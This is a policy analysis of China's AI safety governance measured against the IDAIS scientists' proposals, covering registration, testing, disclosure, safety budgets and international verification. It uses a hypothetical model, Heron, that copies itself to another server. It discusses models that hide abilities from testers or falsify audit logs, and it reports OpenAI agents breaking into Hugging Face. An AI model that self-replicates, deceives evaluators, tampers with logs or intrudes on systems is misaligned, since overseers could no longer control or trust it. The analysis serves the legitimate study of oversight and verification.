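None of the five groups covers a model that copies itself, deceives its testers or resists shutdown. The pass marks also suit everyday content better than catastrophic risks. A model can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it may cross one of the Beijing red lines by giving real help with a weapon of mass destruction just once.

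### An invented model under both systems

Suppose a Chinese company plans a model called Heron with 2.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training it would take 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. That is about 50% more than the largest training runs behind released Chinese models, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, citing the research group Epoch AI. Suppose also that China had adopted the scientists' plan with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, though the scientists never proposed a number.

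The scientists' plan would require the company to register Heron before training began. China's generative AI rules don't require it to file anything at that stage, because it is not yet offering a service. The company may need an ethics review, but its own committee can carry that out.

Halfway through training, the company's testers discover that Heron can copy itself to another server if they give it ordinary administrator's tools. Under the Venice plan, this would cross an early-warning threshold. The company would have to show in a safety case why Heron will not do the same outside the laboratory, and the government could suspend training until experts agreed. Under China's rules, the engineers may well stop and fix the problem, but they decide alone and don't have to tell anyone.

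The company then uses Heron internally to write code for Heron's successor. The Oxford proposal covers the use of a model as well as its sale, so the government would know about this internal use. China's generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

Next, the company turns Heron into a chatbot, so the Chinese rules now apply in full. Heron passes the assessment because it handles political questions carefully and refuses crude requests. It is not tested for the ability to copy itself. A much smaller model that talked freely about forbidden political subjects would fail the same assessment, though it would need only limited testing under the Venice plan. Each system would therefore approve some models that the other would stop.

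Finally, the company publishes Heron's weights. The Oxford signatories wanted copies and derivatives registered too, but this would be hard to enforce because people can download and modify a model anonymously. In China, publishing weights does not in itself count as offering a service, but every company that builds a public chatbot on Heron has to file or register that chatbot. The regulator therefore learns about some derivatives, but it would not learn about a criminal's private copy.

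According to Concordia AI, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, also argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models and track their spread. They propose a permanent risk assessment centre that would sort models into three tiers, by capability and by how widely copies could circulate. They do not think open-source models urgently need regulation yet, though they say a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

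Heron might also have to go on a second register. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on the core technology of large models. Companies must already register transfers of the listed technologies abroad, although the controls are not yet final. According to ChinaTalk, a model is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on public rankings. Heron would meet the parameter threshold but not the compute threshold.

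This brings official policy closer to the Beijing proposal, because a Chinese government register now uses a compute threshold. But companies register transfers abroad rather than training runs, so the requirement doesn't cover models that stay in China. They report the recipient and the intended use, but not safety test results. It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as a transfer, although the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

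By late 2026, China required registration for public AI services and certain transfers abroad, but no known official text called for registering training runs themselves.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the draft AI laws

A law could fill this gap, but the October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law did not. While legislators were considering it, Singh, a journalist for India's *Business Standard*, reported that they were tightening the rules on AI safety and ethics. The adopted amendment's article on AI gives developers no new duties, though the regulator could later cite it to justify stricter rules.

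The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards a comprehensive AI law, according to DigiChina's forum that August on an expert proposal. Three groups of legal scholars have since published drafts. None of the drafts has official standing, but they show which of the scientists' demands Chinese lawyers consider workable.

The first group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a model law in 2023 that would have required companies to get a government permit to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list" of risky systems. They would only have had to make a filing for everything else. The permit to develop is the closest any of the drafts comes to the Venice idea of approval before further training. In early 2026 the group outlined a fourth version that addresses "extreme safety risks". According to Concordia AI, it would require developers of foundation models, the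 large general models on which other products are built, to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from one system to another.

A second group, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, published its draft in 2024. In CSET's translation, Article 9 would require developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audits. The draft also classes foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use as "critical AI" with additional duties. This is close to the Beijing signatories' threshold, although the draft does not set the level. Its audits are weaker than those in the Venice proposal because the company sets up the audit mechanism itself and Article 9 does not require an independent auditor.

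In 2025, an update to one expert draft added protection for whistleblowers, according to Concordia AI. This would matter in a case like Heron's, where an employee might be the only person able to tell the regulator that the model had copied itself. The third group, at Nanjing University, chose a short statement of principles that would leave such details to later regulations (Concordia AI, 2026).

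Progress towards a law has been slow. Zhang Linghan, lead author of one of the expert drafts, maintains that the approach is changing and has not stalled. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* summarises her argument that legislators can build AI provisions into existing laws, for instance by revising the Road Traffic Safety Law. This works well for AI in cars, which already have a law and a regulator, but it would do less for a training run, which does not belong to any established sector. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation (The Straits Times, 2026). Research comes before drafting, however, and as a diplomat he does not control the legislature's schedule.

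### Grading and testing before release

Technical standards are moving faster than the law. In April 2026, TC260 listed the "classification and grading" of AI application security among its priorities for the year. A grading standard would let regulators demand more from companies as the risk rises, as the Venice scientists proposed. But it would grade applications, whereas the Venice thresholds concern what a model can do. A model that could help someone build a weapon might get a low grade as a homework tutor and a high one in a power station, even though it has the same ability in both.

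The people in charge of this work may be sympathetic to the scientists. In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group chaired by Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai laboratory had tested models against its own red lines. One of the vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI. The other vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and an information security testing centre, so the group will also represent more traditional concerns.

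In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its voluntary AI safety benchmark, which added tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI points out that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas. The first results were for AI agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT has usually left model names out of its published results, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer product, and regulators could not use them to block a dangerous one.

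Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had also started to build a state-led benchmark. Chen gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of what it would address, and neither is on the scientists' list.

The October export proposal could push companies towards more serious tests. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI with powerful cyber capabilities, including high success rates at escaping sandboxes and at self-replication. A company would have to measure these abilities to know whether the ban applied to its model. If the ministries adopt this part unchanged, some Chinese developers would for the first time have a legal reason to test for behaviour that the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out. However, a company that found these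 abilities would lose a market, so it may prefer not to test thoroughly.

In early November an official of the state planning agency said that China would build security measures into AI development, and the agency said it was speeding up work on safety standards and ethical guidelines. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report no requirement that developers prove a model safe before release. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure that the American developer Anthropic has advocated. China relies on obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside tests.

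By late 2026, official Chinese texts recommended tests for dangerous capabilities, but only in general terms. They still did not mention a safety case that an independent expert must approve.

### What companies promise and publish

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed AI safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open to outside oversight and do research on frontier safety. Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken. CAICT then asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 how they had organised their safety teams and which test data they used. It also pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's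 frameworks for evaluating dangerous capabilities.

The commitments share some aims with the scientists' proposals, but they do not require companies to prove anything, and they include no capability threshold at which a company must stop. Three Chinese companies have signed separate international commitments from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which Concordia AI notes put more emphasis on thresholds. In February 2026, 13 companies signed commitments on AI agents. All of these commitments are voluntary.

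Chinese companies have published little evidence that would let outsiders check the safety of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models had such results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

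These figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Developers often release many sizes and variants of one model, and a count of releases counts a tiny variant the same as the flagship. The period also begins before ChatGPT, when few companies anywhere published safety tests. Companies may have run tests in private, and the Cyberspace Administration's assessments need not be public. A general report, like the one Alibaba published in 2025 on its alignment measures and red teaming, would not count unless readers could match its results to a particular model. But auditors and independent experts need results for particular models, and nine in more than five years is very few.

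Weak disclosure is also a problem outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its standards are demanding, but it applied them to all three.

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 came closer than most to the staged release that the scientists wanted. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Before releasing the weights, it published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, had vetted security partners evaluate the model, and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

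Zhipu had no legal obligation to do this, and it gave outsiders a chance to find problems before anyone could download the model. But the company chose its own evaluators and announced the length of the delay at the start, which suggests that it expected to release the model after the tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary safeguards with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use their most capable hacking models. Zhipu can no longer require registration, because anyone can run the published weights.

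Other companies became more cautious that autumn, after the government proposed its export ban. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of new models, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since it is easier to charge for a model whose weights are not published.

Companies' attitudes seem to have changed less. Participants at the World AI Conference in July 2026 told the Asia Society, an American non-profit, that Chinese frontier laboratories mostly treat safety as a compliance requirement rather than a research priority of their own (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). This attitude follows naturally from a filing system that rewards companies for passing a content test.

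### A third of the research budget

The Oxford signatories called on leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They also called on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The Beijing signatories repeated the figure for both developers and government funders. The Venice signatories dropped it and asked instead for global funds for independent safety research that would grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's AI research spending.

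No known official Chinese text sets a share of money or compute for AI safety or mentions the one-third proposal. Official plans support research on safety technology in general terms but set no minimum spending.

Zhipu, whose chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in 2024, illustrates what spending a third of a research and development budget on safety would mean. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing, the company reported research and development spending of about 2.2 billion yuan for that year. A third of that is about 730 million yuan (roughly 100 million US dollars), more than twice the company's total 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan.

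That sum assumes that Zhipu would take the money from its other research. If it kept spending 2.2 billion yuan on everything else, it would have to spend 1.1 billion on safety to bring safety to a third of the total, which would rise to 3.3 billion. Both estimates are upper limits on the extra cost, because the company was already doing some safety work in 2024, although it did not report how much.

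The amount also depends on what counts as safety. The Oxford signatories wanted research to make systems follow their designers' intentions, resist malicious users, avoid rare failures and stay under human control. Companies already do some of this in ordinary product development, since customers want a chatbot that follows instructions and rarely fails. A Chinese company could count that work, along with the political content filtering it has to do anyway, and might then report spending a third on safety without doing any new research on the dangers that worried the signatories. An auditor would need a much narrower definition of safety research.

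Chinese developers could also object that they have less computing power to spare. Several people at the 2026 conference told the Asia Society that American restrictions on chips leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing. This is a fair point about absolute amounts, though it is also convenient for companies that want the restrictions lifted. It is weaker against the one-third proposal, under which a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's compute would have to set aside only a tenth as much.

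ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has made the most specific promise about resources. In October 2026 its research division, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that the newspaper The Paper called it the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. That claim raises doubts about the 2024 commitments, in which 17 companies had already promised dedicated safety teams, though the earlier teams may have dealt mainly with content and security. Seed said its new team would have computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. But the team was starting with ten researchers, and Seed gave no figure that outsiders could compare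 with a third.

ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* concludes that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", and estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at 250 to 600 million dollars a year. On that estimate, Zhipu's third for 2024 would have equalled between a sixth and two fifths of annual Western donations.

Chinese donors are unlikely to make up the difference. Charities in China received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and only around 10% of the Chinese total went to scientific research. The 2016 Charity Law places charities under the Party's leadership, which favours causes the state already approves of, such as schools and hospitals. A separate law requires foreign donors to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities.

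Most safety research therefore depends on companies and the state. The largest institutions doing it, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also build models, so safety research competes with other work for staff and computing power. As a result, according to ChinaTalk, young researchers can find few full-time jobs in the field after university. A government that adopted the one-third proposal would at first have trouble finding enough trained people to fund, though steady funding would also persuade more graduates to stay.

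## International bodies and verification

A government that makes its companies register training runs and prove their models safe puts them at a disadvantage if other governments do nothing. The IDAIS signatories therefore wanted states to adopt the same minimum rules and be able to verify one another's compliance. Chinese officials have also called for international institutions since October 2023, and in July 2026 China founded one in Shanghai. But its main purpose is to help countries develop AI, and China has not accepted foreign inspection of its models, laboratories or data centres in any known official text.

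### The body that the scientists proposed

In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories asked for "multilateral institutions and agreements" to govern the development of AGI, according to IDAIS. The institutions would have mechanisms to enforce the red lines and would make sure that countries shared the benefits of AI broadly. The signatories did not describe the institutions further.

They were more specific in Venice that September, proposing an international body to bring together the national authorities that each state would set up for AI incidents. The body would make sure that states adopted a "minimal set of effective safety preparedness measures" (IDAIS), including model registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. The authorities would also write a global contingency plan for severe incidents. Bank regulators already work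 in a similar way through the Basel Committee, which agrees on minimum rules that each country then writes into its own law.

Such a body would let one state learn whether another had a register, tripwires and an emergency plan, but not necessarily what was on the register. A list of a country's largest training runs would show its rivals much about its plans, and the Venice signatories did not ask authorities to hand over their registers at the start. But they expected states to eventually declare significant training runs to one another and to want proof that the declarations were true.

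The signatories saw this body as a beginning and wanted, in the longer term, an international regime to "prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". Such a regime would give an institution a say in whether a company may build a model, which no international organisation has today.

China would also have trouble choosing whom to send, since CnAISDA has no powers at home and the Cyberspace Administration has used its powers mainly to control content.

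The Shanghai signatories of July 2025 proposed a similar body. According to a summary in Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the body would bring together national AI safety agencies to share information about risks and promote standard protocols for evaluation and verification. The summary includes none of the penalties that the scientists had proposed in Beijing and Venice.

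### Market access as a penalty

The Beijing signatories wanted to enforce the red lines through trade. Their proposal would work roughly like this:

1. States agree on global standards that keep AI systems from crossing the red lines.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own regulations.
3. International auditors examine whether a state's regulations meet the standards.
4. AI products from a state that fails the audit lose access to global markets.

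The auditors in this plan examine regulations, so one state would learn what another state's law requires of developers but not whether they comply. In Venice, the signatories spoke more broadly of making market access depend on "compliance with global standards", which could also cover what companies do in practice.

The threat would matter to Chinese companies. Asia Society reports that selling the use of their models abroad has become the main source of growth for Chinese developers, because customers at home pay little for text and chatbot services. China could put the same pressure on American developers only if many other countries joined in, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China and so have no sales there to lose.

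It would also miss some of the most dangerous cases, because models used only inside a company or by a military never enter a market. Customs officers can't stop people from downloading free model weights, although a government could forbid its own companies to build products on them.

A state that failed the audit would probably say that its competitors had designed the test to keep its products out. Official Chinese texts contain the basis for this complaint. In the chair's statement issued during the 2026 World AI Conference, which Jiemian News published, the chair suggested international trade rules for AI that would "ensure fair participation in global competition by enterprises from all countries". The chair wanted these rules to keep markets open, whereas the scientists wanted rules that could close markets to unsafe AI.

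### How one state could check another

The Venice signatories admitted that many of the necessary techniques did not exist yet. They proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, with money from governments, philanthropists and companies, to develop them. They wanted researchers from several countries to build the techniques together and try to break them, so that no government would have to rely on a tool that only its rival understood.

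They listed independent audits, software and hardware as ways of checking, each of which would reveal something different. Suppose the Chinese government declares Heron, the invented model from the previous section, to the United States. The government states that the training run took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and that Heron cannot copy itself to another server. The Americans want to check both statements.

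The signatories had in mind mechanisms built into AI chips, which might help verify the size of the run by recording how much the chips have calculated. Suppose the data centre has 20,000 chips and each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ per second, so training Heron should take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. If the records show 70 days of continuous work, the chips did twice the declared amount of calculation, and the company has to explain the rest. It may have trained a second model or simply served customers. The records also would not cover a data centre that China had not declared.

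Software could connect a test result to a particular model by keeping an audit trail, a log of what a developer did and when. The log could show that the company tested the finished Heron and not a weaker early version. But the company controls the computers that store the log, and the model may be able to falsify it too, so the log would need protection from both.

Auditors would learn the most, because the access that the Venice signatories wanted for them would let them interview Heron's engineers and repeat the self-copying test. They could also learn trade secrets, including how the company had trained the model. The signatories therefore wanted "privacy-preserving" methods, which would let a state confirm a result without seeing the weights or the training data.

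None of these methods would help if Heron recognised the test and hid its abilities. The company could honestly report the result and the auditors could confirm it, but both governments would still be wrong about what Heron can do. Verification between states therefore depends on solving the problem of deception that the Shanghai signatories raised in 2025.

Using chips to verify AI development would also be difficult between China and the United States. Asia Society reports that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on chips from the American company Nvidia, which they access through partners outside China. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a monitoring mechanism that American industry had built into those chips. The governments of the countries where the chips are located could in principle inspect the data centres without asking Beijing. If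 Chinese developers move to Huawei's chips, Washington would have to trust a mechanism that Huawei had built.

### China's proposals at the United Nations

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but does not specify what powers the institution should have. China made this proposal nearly five months before the Beijing statement, so its diplomats did not get the general idea of an international institution from the Beijing meeting.

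The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has thirteen points, most of them about development, including infrastructure, data, energy, industry and help for poorer countries (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The eleventh point calls the UN the "main channel" and supports two new UN mechanisms, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel consists of experts who assess the evidence about AI, and the Dialogue is a meeting of governments, but neither can inspect laboratories or punish states.

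The plan's tenth point, on safety, is the part closest to the Venice proposal and includes the "sharing of threat information". But in cybersecurity, "threat information" usually means details of attacks and the weaknesses they exploit. A government could share all of these without disclosing that one of its companies had trained a model able to copy itself.

The plan and the Venice statement also refer to mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests instead of repeating them. Geopolitechs translates the phrase in the plan as "mutual recognition of safety testing platforms". The scientists in Venice wanted states to recognise each other's safety frameworks once those states all required developers to prove that powerful models were safe. The plan lists recognition among ways to help developing countries and sets no common standard of proof, so countries would have to take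 each other's results on trust.

Geopolitechs contrasts the plan with the American AI Action Plan, which the White House had released three days earlier. The American plan emphasised American leadership in setting global standards, and China's support for the UN looked more generous by comparison. That support also required little of China, because the UN bodies place few obligations on their members.

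The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Asia Society describes it as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI governance. It received more than 1,500 submissions, in which most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries to acquire AI skills, infrastructure and applications. China's emphasis on development is therefore common among governments, and it probably wins more support at a UN forum than a proposal for inspections would.

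Chinese officials have consistently supported both bodies. In July 2026 the chair of the World AI Conference expressed this support and also called for "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries". No known official proposal would give either body the power to check what a state reports.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, in his opening speech at that year's World AI Conference. According to Asia Society, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

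The reported founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. No major Western democracy signed, so the organisation does not include the United States, where China's main competitors in frontier AI are based, or Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests models from several countries.

The chair's statement calls WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organisation on AI and says its purpose is to bridge "the AI divide". It is meant to help countries of the Global South develop AI faster and strengthen their ability to innovate, apply the technology and govern it. Its principles include equality, multilateralism, and respect for the UN Charter, national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations. Any country may join, and the organisation is to keep in touch with other international bodies. *President Xi Jinping Attends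 the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of Xi's speech, describes WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South".

WAICO's functions include helping its members learn to govern AI, but there is no sign that it would govern the members themselves. Equality would also mean something different in the scientists' Venice plan. WAICO treats Laos and China as equal sovereign states, whereas the Venice plan would base a country's duties on its developers, so China's would be far heavier than Laos's.

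The table compares WAICO with the scientists' proposals and with the two UN bodies that China supports.

| | Scientists' proposals (Beijing and Venice) | WAICO | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | National AI safety authorities | Governments; open to all; 29 founding signatories | All UN members in the Dialogue; experts on the panel |
| Purpose | Prevent catastrophe and share benefits | Help developing countries build, use and govern AI | Assess the evidence and discuss governance |
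| Information duties | Register models, disclose, report incidents; later declare large training runs | None among its stated functions | No duty to report models or incidents |
| Inspection | International audit of national rules; checks by auditors, software and chips | None among its stated functions | None |
| Penalties | Loss of market access | None among its stated functions | None |
| National sovereignty | States accept outside checks | Respect for sovereignty is a founding principle | States take part as equals and keep control of their own rules |

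Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference for Asia Society, describes two interpretations of WAICO. In the competitive interpretation, China wants a parallel institution that sets standards and makes developing countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN produces anything binding. In the complementary interpretation, WAICO's training and access to computing would fit with the Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed. Graylin thinks China's intentions are competitive but that what the organisation does will be complementary.

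This judgement is plausible but early, since WAICO had no work programme at the time. Graylin suggested watching for the first one, and for whether any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would ask for observer status. On either interpretation, WAICO does not do what the Venice signatories wanted from an international body, because a member could meet all its stated principles and still keep every dangerous model secret.

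### The World Internet Conference plan

Some Chinese experts have tried to combine the two designs. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025, with contributions from about 40 experts in China and abroad. According to Concordia AI's summary, the experts observed that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border safety evaluations of frontier models, and they wanted the UN at the centre of a system with many more members.

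Under the system, countries would first agree on which risks could threaten human survival, including joint limits on using AI in sensitive work on weapons of mass destruction and missiles. They would then share evaluation tools and testing platforms, which would give early warning across borders. If a catastrophic risk appeared, they could activate an emergency protocol that included suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment.

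The UN setting and wide membership match China's official position, while the shared testing and the power to halt experiments are much closer to the Venice statement. Concordia AI's summary does not answer the hardest questions, which are who would decide that a risk was catastrophic and whether a state could refuse to stop. A shared evaluation platform would show other countries how a model behaves in a test, but only if the developer submitted the model.

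An international halt would also need someone in each country with the legal power to carry it out. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, argued in an essay that China's State Council should have this power. Concordia AI reports that he proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, under strict conditions, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou conceded that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether China needed a comprehensive AI law.

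The conference's organiser, the Cyberspace Administration, has not adopted the plan. Concordia AI thinks the report could still influence the regulator, because the two work so closely together. One element has since appeared in a more official setting, the World AI Conference chair's statement of July 2026, which called for crisis management and emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale". But that sentence concerns terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who misuse AI, and does not cover the case Zeng's group had added, a laboratory whose own experiment has gone wrong.

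### The China–US dialogue

China has gone further towards exchanging safety information with the United States than with the UN. Xi Jinping and President Donald Trump agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Their governments had just held a first round, which took place during trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led that round.

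The two governments use different names for the talks. China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), while the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). American officials said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But Xinhua's account of the leaders' next meeting still refers to artificial intelligence (quoted in Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*).

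The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue," could mislead readers who know the term from the scientists. They use it for a system far beyond human ability, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Such a dialogue therefore covers chatbots and hacking tools, and its title does not show that either government expects machines to surpass humanity.

Officials also described the agenda differently. According to China's readout in September, Xi proposed that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would bring the talks closer to the Venice proposals, but sharing testing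 methods would not show either side how the other's models performed.

The most detailed Chinese agenda for the November AI dialogue with the United States came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up concrete issues in November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. The governments would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also suggested giving other countries a voice.

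Unlike official Chinese texts on international AI governance, this agenda includes consequences for failing to report. It also puts loss of control and models that escape at the centre of the talks. Graylin had returned from Shanghai in July believing that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support from Chinese regulators, and that cooperation against hackers and weapon-makers had better prospects. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month, and the details that emerged afterwards may have changed some minds in Beijing. But Yuyuan Tantian does not speak formally for the government, so its article shows at most what some officials were considering.

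The incident channel would be useful even without inspection. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, gave the example of AI agents that enter sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure without government orders. The affected side might mistake the intrusion for an attack, and a channel would let the other side explain quickly. However, each government would hear only what the other chose to report and could not check it. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

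The next round was due in November, on the 27th according to United Daily News. Trump and Xi met before then, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the broadcaster NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, and the United States had not yet published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

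On 24 November, ahead of the round, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By then the talks had produced an agreement to set up an incident channel, promises to compare testing methods, and undefined guardrails, none of which required companies in either country to do anything.

The talks also depend on the state of the trade relationship. The Venice signatories had asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". China and the United States instead gave the subject to their trade negotiators. This has an advantage, since He and Bessent are senior, meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But they deal with disputes that could easily stop the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened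 restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

### Sovereignty and inspection

In intrusive verification, foreign or international inspectors directly examine a country's models, records or data centres. On the four-degree scale, official Chinese texts recommend an international AI institution, shared information about threats and common technical standards. International audits, penalties for states that break the rules, and intrusive verification are absent from these texts.

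Chinese officials rarely argue against inspection directly, because few governments have proposed it, but they promote principles that would make it difficult. The Action Plan calls for global governance based on "respect for national sovereignty and development differences". Xi wants the world to form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If every state has to agree, any state can block an inspection of its own laboratories.

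In his Shanghai speech, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. He presumably meant American restrictions on chips, but a Chinese diplomat could use the same argument against a country that refused Chinese models after they failed a safety audit.

These principles do not rule out inspection. States give up some control whenever they sign a treaty, but they do so as sovereigns. China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has nearly universal membership and the same rules for all members. Beijing sets both conditions for AI as well.

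The objection about equality is stronger, at least at present. Chinese officials could fairly ask who would write the thresholds and train the inspectors, since the countries with the most experience of testing frontier models are mainly American allies. The Venice signatories partly answered this by proposing that researchers from many countries develop the methods together, but they had no answer for a government that did not want others to know how good its models were.

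Common tests attract more interest than inspection. Graylin reports that several people at the 2026 conference volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), possibly linked to the UN. He considered this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation that he came across. The IAEA publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, which are voluntary for most countries, and also sends inspectors to check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. A standard for AI evaluation resembles the safety standards, and support for it does not imply support for inspections of AI.

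Graylin also describes a proposal from a conference session on AGI that would avoid the problem of trust. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules and signals to keep their warships from colliding, without inspecting each other's fleets. For AI, countries would share definitions of incidents, reporting forms and tests, while keeping their own laws. A state would then understand another state's report, but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

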